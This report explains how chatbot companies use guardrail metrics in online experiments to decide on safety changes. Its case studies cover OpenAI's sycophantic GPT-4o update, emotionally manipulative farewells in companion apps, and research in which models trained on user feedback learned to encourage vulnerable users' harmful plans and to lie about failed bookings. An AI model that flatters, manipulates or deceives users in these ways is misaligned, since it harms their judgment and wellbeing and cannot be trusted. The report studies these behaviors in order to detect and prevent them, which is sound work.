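# Using Guardrail Metrics from Online Experiments to Govern Safety Changes in Deployed Chatbots

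## What are guardrail metrics, and how are chatbots tested on live users?

A guardrail metric is a measure that must not get worse by more than a set amount if a company is to release a product change. The idea comes from web experimentation. Search engines, retailers and social networks first try changes on a random sample of users, tracking both the number they hope to improve and a longer list of things they do not want to damage, such as loading speed or revenue. Chatbot companies now use the same method to test new models, new wordings of the hidden instructions that steer a model, and safety restrictions, meaning any limits on what a chatbot does for safety's sake.

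Online experiments are not well suited to testing safety restrictions. The method developed around frequent effects that appear quickly, such as clicks, purchases and abandoned pages. The harms that a safety restriction should prevent are mostly rare, and some take months to develop, while its downsides for the company, such as annoyed users and shorter chats, can appear in the data within days.

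### How an A/B test works

An A/B test, or online experiment, randomly splits users into two groups. The control group keeps the current version of the product, and the treatment group gets the changed version. Because assignment is random, the groups differ at the start only by chance, so a later difference too large to be chance was caused by the change. The average difference the change causes is called the treatment effect. Comparing usage before and after a launch gives much weaker evidence, because a school holiday can affect usage as much as a new feature does.

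Engineers first have to choose what to randomize. They usually randomize users, though the identifiers used to track them can be unreliable. Microsoft's experimentation team warns in *Patterns of Trustworthy Experimentation* that people who clear their browser cookies may be put in the other group on their next visit, which spoils any estimate of long-term effects. Accounts are more stable identifiers than cookies. Randomizing individual messages would yield far more data points, but a chatbot's replies depend on earlier ones, so a conversation that switches between versions doesn't provide evidence about either version.

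The arithmetic is short. Take invented numbers: 100,000 users in each group, of whom 60.0% in control and 59.5% in treatment come back the following week. The estimated effect is −0.5 percentage points. Its standard error, a measure of how far luck alone tends to push such an estimate, is

$$SE=\sqrt{\frac{p_T(1-p_T)}{n_T}+\frac{p_C(1-p_C)}{n_C}}$$

where $p$ is the share of users who return, $n$ is the number of users, and $T$ and $C$ stand for treatment and control. Here it comes to about 0.22 points. The 95% confidence interval runs 1.96 standard errors to either side of the estimate, from −0.93 to −0.07. If the company repeated the experiment many times, about 95% of the intervals it calculated this way would contain the true effect. This one excludes zero, so the drop is probably real, but it could be trivial or close to a full point. Halving the width of the interval would take four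 times as many users.

Published chatbot experiments follow the same pattern. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) describes a production chatbot whose engineers test every model update on live users, typically for a week with 10% of traffic in each group. *SAGE* (2026) describes a faster system. Software proposes new instructions for a chatbot, a clinical review removes unsuitable candidates, and up to three of the remaining candidates run against the current version for about 48 hours. The test measures success by the share of users who return the next day.

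Many changes affect only a few users, and data from everyone else can hide the effect. This happened when Microsoft added a weather answer to its search engine Bing. Most people in the test never searched for the weather, and the first analysis found no effect. Microsoft solved the problem with counterfactual logging, in which the system recorded, for each search in the control group, whether it would have shown the weather answer. Analysts could then compare those searches with the ones where the answer was shown.

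Companies usually release a change in stages rather than to half their users at once. Microsoft describes a rollout that may begin with employees or beta testers, then move to 1% of ordinary traffic, 5%, 10% and upward, with the metrics checked again at each step. Small early stages limit the damage that a bad change can do. They also have little power, which is the probability of detecting an effect of a given size if it exists, so finding no harm at 1% rules out only large failures.

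### Success metrics and guardrail metrics

The success metric is the measure that a change is meant to improve. *A dirty dozen* (Dmitriev and colleagues, 2017), drawing on practice at Microsoft, defines guardrail metrics as measures that the company does not want to harm significantly when it releases a feature, even though they do not clearly show that the feature succeeded. Page load time was a guardrail metric for Bing.

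The standard handbook is *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments* (2020) by Kohavi, Tang and Xu, who drew on work at companies that each ran more than 20,000 experiments a year. Its chapter *Sample Ratio Mismatch and Other Trust-Related Guardrail Metrics* separates organizational guardrails, which protect the business, from trust-related ones, which show whether the experiment itself is sound. The basic trust-related check compares group sizes. If engineers planned an even split and one group is clearly smaller, something has removed users from it, and the comparison is no longer fair. A chatbot filter that blocked conversations without logging them would cause this problem, and the missing users would be the ones the filter had acted on.

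Success and guardrail metrics also go wrong in different ways. In Spotify's *What is a Guardrail Metric?*, the music company points out that the main danger with a success metric is a false positive: the team releases something useless. With a guardrail metric it is a false negative, in which the team misses real damage and releases something harmful. Spotify reports that it rolls back 42% of its experiments after guardrail metrics detect regressions, though it adds that the figure includes experiments whose success metric simply failed to improve, so the share that guardrails alone stopped must be lower. Nor does a worse guardrail settle the matter at Spotify. The team may accept the loss if the gain is worth it. (The formal tool for "not worse by more than a margin fixed in advance" is the non-inferiority test.)

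The developers of GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, set target metrics before each experiment and judge the outcome by those metrics, the full set of guardrails and hands-on testing (*Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot*, 2026). They do not adjust their significance tests for the number of metrics. With twenty metrics and the usual 5% threshold, about one would look significant by chance even if the change had no effect, which is a good reason not to base a decision on a single metric.

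In AI, "guardrail" more commonly means a safeguard around a language model, such as a content filter. *Beyond the Comfort Zone* (2024), a study of Microsoft product teams based on 26 interviews and 332 survey responses, uses the word this way when it lists "extensive guardrails" among the solutions already in wide use. In this report, "guardrail" always means a metric.

### Safety restrictions and the two decisions

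ChatGPT uses most kinds of safety restriction. Its models refuse some requests and answer only the safe part of others. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the system card, or published safety report, for the August 2026 versions, describes a separate filter that should stop graphic sexual text before it reaches the user. It also describes stricter rules on subjects such as romantic roleplay and eating disorders for users the company believes are under 18. ChatGPT suggests taking a break during long sessions; a stricter version would limit session length. Parents can turn off features on a teenager's linked account, and a router can send a message to a more cautious model.

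Some of these restrictions are in the software around the model, so engineers can switch them on for a random half of users while keeping everything else the same. A refusal habit that comes from training is harder to isolate because the new model may also differ in tone, speed and knowledge, and the A/B test measures the combined effect. Microsoft advises breaking a complex change into simple ones, each with its own hypothesis, but this is often impractical for a trained model.

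Companies use guardrail metrics in two kinds of decisions that are easy to confuse. In the first, a company may want to release a product change that it expects people to like, such as a warmer tone. A safety metric can serve as the guardrail, requiring that the warmer model not produce more replies that foster emotional dependence. In the second, the company may want to release a safety restriction, with fewer harmful replies as the success metric. If the guardrail is a usage metric, a fall in return visits can lead the company to withhold or weaken the restriction.

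The rule "release nothing that breaches a guardrail" puts users' safety ahead of growth when applied to the warmer tone, but growth ahead of safety when applied to the restriction. The second outcome can happen without anyone choosing it, because guardrails began as protection for the business and Microsoft recommends computing the same core set of metrics for every experiment. A team that sends a safety restriction through the ordinary release process will therefore probably inherit usage guardrails that someone else chose for other purposes.

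It is still reasonable to check whether a restriction harms users. A filter can cause false refusals, where the chatbot turns down requests that its own rules allow and people don't get answers they need. *CharacterFlywheel* tracks the false refusal rate. OpenAI ran a comparable check in May 2026 when it introduced safety summaries, short notes that carry warning signs from one conversation into later ones. According to OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026), safe responses in suicide and self-harm cases that spanned several conversations improved by 39% on the default model. The company then tested ordinary chats and found no meaningful preference between replies with and without the summaries. This was internal testing, not an A/B test, but OpenAI was right to check whether the restriction made the product worse for people it was not aimed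 at.

### What companies log and what they say they optimize

Telemetry is data that a product logs automatically as people use it. Microsoft's *How to Evaluate LLMs* lists the telemetry its teams collect for features built on language models: the share of prompts and responses that a content filter blocks, thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, how heavily users reword a prompt before trying again, conversation length, days of active use, and whether new users stay. Microsoft cautions that few people give thumbs ratings and that those who do are not typical. Developers can also use telemetry to change the product. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* describes a router that chooses between models and learns continuously from signals such as users switching models by hand.

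Most of the data from a live test records what users did. Return visits and messages per user are engagement metrics, which measure how much people use a product but can't show whether a reply hurt someone. The company learns of some harms through complaints, classifier flags, lawsuits or press reports. To learn how common a behavior is, it has to grade a random sample of conversations and estimate the behavior's prevalence, which is the share of all messages, conversations or users in which it occurs.

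In *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (August 4, 2025), OpenAI said it cares less about time spent or clicks than about whether people leave having done what they came for. It also tracks whether they return daily, weekly or monthly, as a sign that the product is useful. OpenAI admitted in the same post that an update earlier that year had made the model too agreeable. Dropping time spent as a goal departs from the usual practice of social media companies. But a return rate is still an engagement metric, and it counts a dependent user's daily visit the same as a satisfied user's.

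Four weeks later, OpenAI's *Vijaye Raji to become CTO of Applications with acquisition of Statsig* (2025) announced the purchase of Statsig, whose software runs A/B tests and switches features on for chosen groups of users. OpenAI said Statsig had already played a central role in how it ships products. The price was $1.1 billion in stock, according to Crouse (2025) in *OpenAI Buys Statsig for $1.1B, Names Raji CTO of Applications*. None of this shows which metrics can stop a release at OpenAI, or how much they can worsen before one is stopped.

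### Offline evaluation and online measurement

Labs can check how a new model behaves in sensitive conversations with an offline evaluation, which runs the model on test prompts without live users. They can also use an online measurement, which estimates how often a behavior occurs in real traffic, during an A/B test or after release. What Microsoft calls a shadow experiment falls between the two. The system generates both the old and the new reply to a real prompt but shows only the old one. Nobody sees the new reply, so the experiment cannot measure how people would react to it.

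OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) explains how offline and online measurements differ. The offline conversations are close to a worst case, since they are typically very long and seeded with bad replies from earlier models. The online measurements cover what people actually type, but undesired replies are so rare and A/B tests so small that the error bars are wide. Their results often conflict. The table gives cases in which the offline score fell against the previous model, taken from that document, OpenAI's *GPT-5.3 Instant System Card* (2026) and the August 2026 card.

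| Model | Behavior | Offline evaluation | Online measurement |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 Instant | Mental health | Slightly worse | Slightly better, low confidence |
| GPT-5.1 Instant | Emotional reliance | Slightly worse | Worse, low confidence |
| GPT-5.1 Thinking | Emotional reliance | Slightly worse | Better, high confidence |
| GPT-5.3 Instant | Self-harm | Worse | No increase in undesirable replies seen |
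| GPT-5.6 Sol (August) | Self-harm, simulated users | Worse (0.967 to 0.901) | No increase in undesirable replies seen |

The last row shows the starkest change. Its score is the share of the model's messages that comply with policy, so the share that violated policy tripled, from 3.3% to 9.9%, in conversations built to be difficult. OpenAI released the model and said it would investigate the disparity. Perhaps ordinary users seldom push the model into the situations where it got worse. Safeguards that OpenAI leaves out when it tests the bare model on disallowed content also protect live users. Or the experiment may have been too small to detect the change. "No increase seen" is consistent with all three explanations, and OpenAI gave no rate or interval that would help to choose between them.

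### A router for conversations that show distress

In September 2025 OpenAI tested a safety restriction on live users, and the test shows most of these difficulties. OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) had announced on September 2 that when the system detected signs of acute distress, a slower reasoning model would answer, whichever model the user had picked. OpenAI argued that reasoning models follow safety guidelines more consistently. By the end of the month the test was running, and subscribers had noticed. One of them, in TechRadar's *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers*, complained of "silent overrides" and "secret safety routers". Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, replied in a statement that Willison (2025) reproduced. He said that the switch applied to sensitive and emotional topics, message by message and only temporarily, and that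 ChatGPT would name the active model if asked. He did not mention how many users were in the test, what OpenAI was measuring, or what result would end it.

The rest of this report uses a hypothetical version as its example. A lab is considering adding a router to its general-purpose chatbot. A classifier would read each message in context, and when it found signs of distress, a more cautious model would write the reply. The lab hopes this would reduce harmful replies, but it worries about false alarms, such as a novelist's suicide scene, and about users who would resent the change of voice.

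The lab randomizes by account. The classifier runs in both groups, but in the control group it only logs a flag and the default model answers as before. This is the same method as in Bing's weather example, and it is badly needed here because most accounts in the test will never trigger the router. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT responses in sensitive conversations* estimates that about 0.07% of users active in a given week show possible signs of psychosis or mania, or about 70 people in a group of 100,000, though distress in general is more common. Analysts should count each user from the first flagged message onward, because the cautious model's reply to that message may change what the person writes next and therefore which later messages are flagged.

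The success metric is the share of replies to flagged users that break the lab's guidelines for such conversations, and return visits in the following week are a guardrail. Suppose that after two weeks, flagged users in the treatment group return less often, by more than chance would explain, while the drop in bad replies is small enough to be chance. Some of the missing users may have given up on the cautious model because they found it cold, and others may have closed the app and called a friend, but the telemetry can't be used to tell these groups apart.

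## Why did good test results not stop the sycophantic GPT-4o update?

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, and withdrew the update days later because of sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter or agree with users at the expense of accuracy or their interests. The update had passed its offline evaluations and done well in an A/B test. But unlike the lab in the router example, which decided to count bad replies, OpenAI had not measured sycophancy before the release.

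OpenAI gave its account on May 2 in a postmortem, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). In November, the New York Times published an investigation, *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, by Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), who interviewed more than 40 current and former employees, some with the company's approval and some anonymously. The two accounts agree on the main events but differ on how clear the warning was.

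### The release and the rollback

According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, engineers built many versions of the update with slightly different training recipes, hoping to improve science, coding and vaguer qualities such as intuition. They chose the handful that scored highest on intelligence and safety evaluations and tested those on samples of users. Four employees told the reporters that users preferred the replies of one version, which employees called HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily.

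By April 2025, the share of users returning daily or weekly had become an important measure at OpenAI. Nick Turley said in an interview for the same article that the company had hired an audience measurement firm in early 2023, and that some colleagues had asked why it mattered whether people used the product at all. OpenAI's postmortem lists "usage patterns" among the things the company checks in A/B tests but does not mention return rates, so the claim that HH did well on daily returns relies on the four employees' accounts.

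Before the full release, the Model Behavior team, which is responsible for ChatGPT's tone, tried HH by hand in what OpenAI calls a "vibe check". A member of the team told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that HH felt off because it was too eager to keep conversations going and validated users in over-the-top language. Three employees said the team opened a Slack channel to discuss the sycophancy. OpenAI described the testing more mildly, writing that some testers found the behavior slightly off, that some worried more about the change in tone and style, and that sycophancy "wasn't explicitly flagged". This could mean that no tester raised it, or only that it was not on the list of things to look for. If the employees are right, people inside the company had identified the sycophancy before the launch.

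OpenAI then had to choose between good test results and the testers' unease. It said it released the update because the users who had tried the model responded well. The rollout began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. Users complained right away that ChatGPT was praising them excessively. One asked, as a joke, whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and the chatbot replied that it had potential. Late on Sunday, engineers changed the model's hidden instructions, or system prompt, to soften the worst of the behavior. On Monday they began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours.

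Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI rolled back to GG, a version from late March that was also sycophantic. Sam Altman, the chief executive, wrote on X that "the last couple of" updates had made the chatbot too flattering, and the reporters count GG among them. OpenAI did not want to go back further because it would have lost GG's gains in math, science and coding. The postmortem mentions none of this and describes the restored version only as more balanced. Both descriptions could be accurate, since GG could be less flattering than HH and still too flattering.

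Later measurements suggest that a lot of sycophancy remained in GPT-4o. In the GPT-5 system card of August 2025, OpenAI compared its new default model with the most recent GPT-4o in early A/B tests, using a random sample of replies. Sycophancy was 69% less prevalent with the new model among free users and 75% less prevalent among paying users. OpenAI had adjusted the system prompt of the GPT-4o version that stayed in service, but according to the card, such adjustments affect a model's replies less than further training does.

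### What the review process measured

The postmortem describes four kinds of checks before a release. The table sets out what each covered in April 2025.

| Check | What it covered | Result for the update | What it left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Math, coding, chat performance, personality, general usefulness | Generally good | Any specific test for sycophancy |
| Expert spot checks | How the model felt to experienced model designers | Slightly off, according to some | A score that could be set against the other results |
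| Safety evaluations | Mostly malicious users, plus high-stakes questions such as suicide and health | Passed | Harm from agreeing too readily with an ordinary user |
| Small A/B tests | Thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences, usage patterns | Users liked it | Whether the replies people liked were flattering |

Only the safety evaluations could formally block a launch, and OpenAI had designed them mainly for people trying to misuse the model. OpenAI used even its hallucination and deception tests more to track progress than to block releases. It treated sycophancy as a matter of personality, which testers were left to judge. OpenAI had researchers working on emotional reliance and mirroring, but their work was not yet part of the release process.

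OpenAI had plenty of data. Lambert (2025), in *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, estimates that a lab like OpenAI looks at something like hundreds of signals before a release. The missing test for sycophancy was also feasible to build. The Model Spec, OpenAI's published rules for its models, already discouraged sycophancy, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries note that OpenAI's competitor Anthropic had developed an evaluation for it in 2022.

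No guardrail metric covered sycophancy, so HH could become much more flattering and still pass. Nothing in either account suggests that the A/B test was faulty. Users in the test probably did like HH on average, since people often prefer answers that agree with them, and the angry posts after the launch came from OpenAI's most vocal users, who may not be typical. The sample was probably large enough to reveal the change. Users noticed the flattery within two days, so it must have been fairly common, and a grader reading a random sample of replies from each group would have had a good chance of finding the difference. OpenAI took this kind of measurement for GPT-5 a few months later.

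Willison thought the biggest mistake was trusting automated evaluations and A/B tests over the vibe checks. Lambert similarly quotes Jeff Bezos, who said that when data and anecdotes disagree, the anecdotes are usually right because the company is measuring the wrong thing. But one bad launch is weak evidence for a general rule. OpenAI has not published how often its testers dislike a model that turns out to be fine, and Lambert notes that models often feel odd and that it is hard to work out what is wrong with them. A more modest rule would have been enough in April. The testers complained about something a grader could count, so OpenAI could have delayed the launch until it had counted it.

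That same spring, OpenAI was more demanding about evidence for a safety restriction. In March it had published research with MIT that surveyed more than 4,000 ChatGPT users and followed 981 people for a month. The heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Safety researchers suggested reminding people in very long sessions to take breaks. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the researchers were unsure how hard to press the product team, and that some colleagues thought the study too small and poorly designed, according to three employees. The idea stalled for months. The skeptics had a point, since heavy use may be a result of loneliness as well as a cause. Still, OpenAI held the break reminder to a higher standard than HH, which it released over testers' doubts on the basis of a favorable A/B test.

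### How thumbs ratings entered the training

After its initial training, a chatbot model goes through reinforcement learning. It writes replies to prompts, several reward signals score them on qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like them, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. For the April update, OpenAI added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. It initially assessed that this and other changes, including ones to memory and the freshness of the data, had together weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Each change had looked beneficial when engineers tested it alone.

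OpenAI has not published the formula, but a weighted average with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose a candid reply scores 0.8 on the primary signal and 0.4 on expected thumbs ratings, while a flattering reply scores 0.5 and 0.9. Let $w$ be the weight on the primary signal:

$$R = w \cdot r_{\text{primary}} + (1-w)\cdot r_{\text{thumbs}}$$

If one change lowers $w$ from 1 to 0.8, the candid reply still scores higher, 0.72 to 0.58. A second change of the same size would be just as harmless on its own. Together they lower $w$ to 0.6, and the flattering reply scores higher, 0.66 to 0.64. Testing each change separately would not reveal this, so the combined model needs its own test for sycophancy.

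Lambert suspects that OpenAI trained a separate model to predict thumbs ratings and that this reward was too easy to exploit. He also relays a remark by OpenAI co-founder John Schulman that sycophancy probably arises when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the answer. Thumbs ratings nearly always come from that person. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* on the episode describes sycophancy as a model adapting its replies to quirks in the people evaluating them, so that it seems better without actually improving.

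The A/B test could not correct for those quirks because it relied on much the same evidence as the training did. OpenAI had trained the model partly on thumbs ratings, then judged it partly on thumbs ratings and other signs of what users liked. A model that had learned to win approval by flattery would be expected to do well in such a test, so the good result was much weaker evidence of quality than it would have been if the training had not used ratings.

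None of the reporting shows that anyone at OpenAI set out to make the model flatter people. Lambert calls the flattery a training and evaluation error, though he reports that a surprising number of respected people in AI thought it was deliberate. He also says that those who train model behavior at the leading labs are not thinking about user retention. He wrote this in May, before the Times reported on HH's daily return rate. Both accounts can be true, because trainers can ignore retention while the people who approve releases pay attention to it.

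### What OpenAI promised and what later system cards show

In its first statement after the rollback, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company admitted to having focused too much on short-term feedback. It promised to give long-term satisfaction more weight and to let users choose among several default personalities. The postmortem added changes to the release process:

- OpenAI would add sycophancy evaluations to its pre-release checks and improve its offline evaluations and A/B tests generally.
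- Problems with hallucination, deception, reliability or personality could block a launch, even if the evidence was only qualitative and the A/B results looked good.
- Hands-on testing would count for more, and some updates would go through an "alpha" phase with users who had volunteered.
- The company would announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations.

The GPT-5 system card shows that OpenAI kept the first promise. Besides the A/B figures, it reports an offline sycophancy score, where lower is better, that fell from 0.145 for GPT-4o to 0.052 for the new default model. OpenAI had also used a sycophancy score as a reward in training. If the same grader supplied both the reward and the evaluation, part of the improvement may reflect what that grader detects, a milder form of the problem with thumbs ratings.

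After that, the published results for ChatGPT's everyday models no longer include sycophancy. The cards for GPT-5.1 in November 2025 and GPT-5.3 Instant in March 2026 contain no figure for it, and the safety sections of OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) don't either. The OpenAI card for the August 2026 models has no section on it. OpenAI may still run the test internally, but outsiders can no longer see whether the behavior that caused the rollback is getting better or worse.

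OpenAI did add the related areas of emotional reliance and mental health to its standard safety review before release, according to its November 2025 card. It had introduced new evaluation sets the month before, as part of work with more than 170 mental health experts. Checks during A/B tests have been less consistent. OpenAI reported on self-harm, mental health and emotional reliance for GPT-5.1, only on self-harm for GPT-5.3 Instant, and on all three again for GPT-5.5 Instant.

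Offline testing has also become broader. For the *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), OpenAI took de-identified conversations broadly representative of recent traffic, had the new model rewrite the last reply in each, and labeled the results automatically. It estimated, for example, that about 0.056% of the model's replies might violate the harassment policy before other safeguards acted. OpenAI calls the method experimental and says its estimates are sometimes significantly biased. The method reflects ordinary use better than a set of difficult prompts does, but it can only count behaviors that someone has defined a label for, so without a label for sycophancy it would also have missed the problem with HH. The card also mentions feedback from nearly 200 early-access partners, which resembles the promised alpha phase, though partners may differ considerably from ordinary volunteers.

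The promise to block launches is the hardest to check because system cards cover only the models OpenAI released. GPT-5.1 Instant is the closest parallel to HH. OpenAI had made it more conversational, and released it weeks after an internal "Code Orange" over competition, despite its weaker results on emotional reliance. OpenAI noted that the model still did better than the August version and said it would investigate. Releasing it may have been reasonable because the online results were so uncertain, and this time the company had at least measured the risk. But the card gives no margin, so readers can't tell how much worse the model would have had to be for OpenAI to hold it back.

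## When do engagement and user ratings mislead about safety?

Flattery probably helped the GPT-4o update do well in its A/B test, and other harmful behaviors can pass a test the same way if they make people stay longer, come back or press thumbs-up. A chatbot that answers a goodbye with a teaser raises message counts and time spent. Dependence raises nearly every engagement metric, since someone who can't make a decision without the chatbot may open it dozens of times a day. False confidence can raise ratings because a definite answer is more satisfying than being told that nobody can know, and the user often can't check the answer.

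The evidence is better for flattery and farewell teasers, which researchers have tested in randomized experiments, than for dependence and false confidence. Researchers have studied dependence in a few month-long trials, but much of the evidence on both comes from classifying real conversations.

### Flattering advice

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two, participants imagined being in a dispute taken from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. The forum had judged every poster to be in the wrong. Participants read a reply that either took their side or agreed with the forum. In the third experiment, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with GPT-4o over eight turns. The preprint of the same title (Cheng,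 Lee and colleagues, 2025) gives the hidden instructions, which told one version of the model to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" and the other to treat them as the opposite.

After the live chat, people who had talked to the flattering version rated themselves as more in the right by 25%, or about one point on a seven-point scale. They were 10% less willing to apologize or otherwise repair the relationship. They also rated the replies 9% higher for quality and said they were 13% more likely to use the model again for similar questions. The effects on judgment were larger in the imagined disputes, where belief in being right rose by 62% and 43% and willingness to repair fell by 28% and 21%. When participants wrote letters to the other person in the dispute, 75% of those who had read a critical reply apologized or admitted fault, compared with 50%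 of those who had read a flattering one.

A company running this as an A/B test would see higher ratings and more return visits for the flattering model. Asking users whether the chatbot had been fair probably wouldn't help, because participants called the flattering version "objective" or "fair" about as often as the critical one. Making the tone cooler probably wouldn't help either, since Cheng and colleagues varied how warm and humanlike the replies sounded and found no significant difference in people's judgments.

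The experiments have limits that matter for guardrail metrics. They compare only endorsement and condemnation, because participants often read "neutral" replies as taking their side. Two successive versions of a real chatbot would differ much less, so the effect on return visits would probably be well below 13%. That figure also reflects what participants said they intended to do after one chat, not whether they returned. In the live chat, nobody knows who was at fault, so a participant who apologized for something blameless would count as a success for the critical model.

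Still, the flattering version endorsed users' actions about as often as leading commercial models did when the researchers tested them in 2025. Across 11 models, AI endorsed people's actions 49% more often than other people did, and it sided with the poster in 51% of the cases where the forum had not. So a lab that makes its model more candid should expect lower ratings and fewer return visits, which would count against the change under an ordinary usage guardrail.

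### Replies that hold people at the goodbye

Companion apps offer characters for friendship or romance, and most earn money from subscriptions, in-app purchases or advertising. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) tested six of these apps, with GPT-4o playing the user. In each of 200 conversations per app, GPT-4o exchanged four pairs of messages with a character and then said it was leaving. On five of the apps, 37.4% of the replies to these goodbyes used emotional manipulation to keep the user there, and the rate ranged from 13.5% on Chai to 59% on PolyBuzz. In some replies the character complained that the user was leaving too soon, and in others it claimed that it would suffer. The sixth app, a wellness companion called Flourish, never did this, so a companion app can evidently do without such replies. The audit can't show whether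 the other companies wrote them in, trained them in by rewarding engagement, or failed to train them out.

To measure the effect, the researchers had 1,161 adults chat with a GPT-4-based companion for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. The companion answered with either a polite farewell or one of five manipulative replies taken from the audit. Participants could leave at once or keep chatting for up to ten minutes. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read one such exchange and rated how likely they would be to stop using the app.

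| Reply to the goodbye | Messages sent afterward | Seconds spent afterward | Intention to quit the app (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polite or neutral farewell | 0.23 | 16 | 46 |
| Teaser ("one more thing") | 3.60 | 98 | 43 |
| Pretending to hold the user back | 1.59 | 63 | 74 |
| Pressure to answer a question | 1.46 | 55 | 60 |
| "You're leaving already?" | 0.98 | 43 | 48 |
| Claiming to need the user | 0.93 | 42 | 70 |

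All five replies kept people chatting longer, but not because people enjoyed them more. Curiosity accounted for part of the teaser's effect, and anger for some of the extra messages after every manipulative reply. In a follow-up with 1,160 people, the teaser raised curiosity, while enjoyment stayed between 55 and 58 out of 100 in every group. The researchers read 250 of the conversations that had continued past the goodbye, and in 75.4% of them the user said again that they wanted to leave. Engagement metrics count these messages, including one that read "You can't stop me", the same as a thank-you.

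The last column matters for companies that have given up time spent as a goal and track retention instead. Retention might eventually expose the needy and coercive replies, because people who saw them said they were more likely to quit. It might not expose the teaser, which kept people longest and did not raise the intention to quit at all. (People who got the teaser every night might feel differently. These participants saw it once, in an app that didn't exist.)

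Engineers can also reward this kind of behavior without meaning to. *CharacterFlywheel*, Meta's report on its AI characters for Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger, describes a model trained to predict whether a user would send another message within ten minutes. Meta's engineers used the predictions to help choose training examples. A farewell teaser would score very well with this model. Nothing in the report suggests that Meta's characters use such teasers, and the audit did not include those characters.

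### Dependence and false confidence in real conversations

Experiments of this kind show what a behavior does, but not how often it occurs. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), from Anthropic and elsewhere, examined 1.5 million Claude.ai conversations from December 12 to 19, 2025. They looked for "disempowerment potential", the risk that a conversation would lead the user to hold false beliefs, make value judgments that were not really their own, or act against their values. A small model screened out irrelevant conversations, and Claude Opus 4.5 rated the rest on a four-step scale from none to severe.

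Severe potential for false beliefs appeared in 0.076% of conversations. At 100 million conversations a day, that would be about 76,000. The most common cause was sycophantic validation, as when the model confirmed a user's theory that relatives and government agencies were spying on them. The second most common was false precision, in which the model made specific claims without the information to support them. The most common subject of these distortions was what another person thought or felt.

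The researchers also found severe dependence. In one group of conversations, people consulted Claude for between 40 and more than 300 exchanges, asked whether they should shower or eat first, and worried about reaching message limits. They would rank among the product's best customers by message count or daily return rate.

User ratings did not reveal the risk either. Sharma and colleagues also studied conversations on which users had chosen to give feedback between late 2024 and late 2025. Those with moderate or severe disempowerment potential got thumbs-up more often than the baseline, for all three kinds of risk. This is a correlation among people who chose to rate, and the topic may explain part of it, since someone discussing a breakup may be more likely to press thumbs-up than someone fixing a spreadsheet. To partly address that problem, the researchers used a preference model, which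 scores replies during training, to compare different replies to the same prompt. Developers had trained the model to favor helpful, honest and harmless answers, but it sometimes gave a higher score to the reply with more disempowerment potential. The researchers also suggest a more innocent explanation for the user ratings, which is that some people simply want to defer to someone else.

Waiting longer before asking for a rating would catch some of these harms. Users who had sent a partner or relative a message that Claude wrote sometimes came back to say they had regretted it immediately. But most of those who had acted on a false belief still held it, so they would presumably still give the conversation a good rating a month later.

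The prevalence figures are rough. The classifier agreed with human raters to within one step more than 95% of the time, but on a four-step scale one step can separate moderate from severe. The figures also describe only the potential for harm. Signs that a user had actually adopted a false belief or acted on one appeared in 0.048% of conversations, which is probably an underestimate because many people never come back to report what happened.

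### Models that learn whom to flatter

An average can also hide a harm that falls on a few people. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) demonstrated this with simulated users in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, before the GPT-4o episode. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that Meta had already trained to be safe. In each of several rounds, the model talked to simulated users, another language model decided whether each user would give a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and training made approved replies more likely.

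In one setting, users told a therapy chatbot that they wanted to do something harmful, such as going back to drugs. Most approved of sensible advice, but a minority, whom the researchers call "gameable", approved when the chatbot encouraged the harmful plan. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to identify them from their background descriptions and encourage them, while still giving everyone else appropriate advice.

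The researchers then ran standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity. The model trained with 2% gameable users scored no worse than it had before training. An A/B test could actually have made it look better. Take the earlier example of 100,000 users per group, 60% of whom return the following week, and suppose the new model raises that share to 90% among the vulnerable 2% and changes nothing for the rest. Overall returns rise by

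$$0.02 \times (90 - 60) = 0.6 \text{ percentage points}$$

with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.2 to 1.0. The company would see a small but statistically significant success.

The remedies only partly worked. Mixing safety examples into the training data did little to stop the harmful behavior in the therapy setting, even when they made up three quarters of the data, though it improved the model's scores on the standard tests. Having another model remove harmful conversations from the training data worked better. But in a setting where the chatbot booked travel and the booking tool failed, the model trained with this filter learned to talk users out of the trip, instead of lying that the booking had gone through as it did without the filter.

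Williams and colleagues simulated all their users and designed some of them to reward bad advice. Later work has confirmed some of their findings. The GPT-4o update showed that thumbs ratings can push a deployed model toward flattery, although it flattered users in general rather than a select few. Meta's engineers reported a similar bias in *CharacterFlywheel*. Users tend to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where compliments and good wishes are common, so a model that predicts thumbs-ups learns to favor flattery. Users also tend to wait for the final answer instead of rating a clarifying question. The predictor therefore favored long answers over clarifying questions, even where asking would have been better, which is one way that ratings can encourage false confidence.

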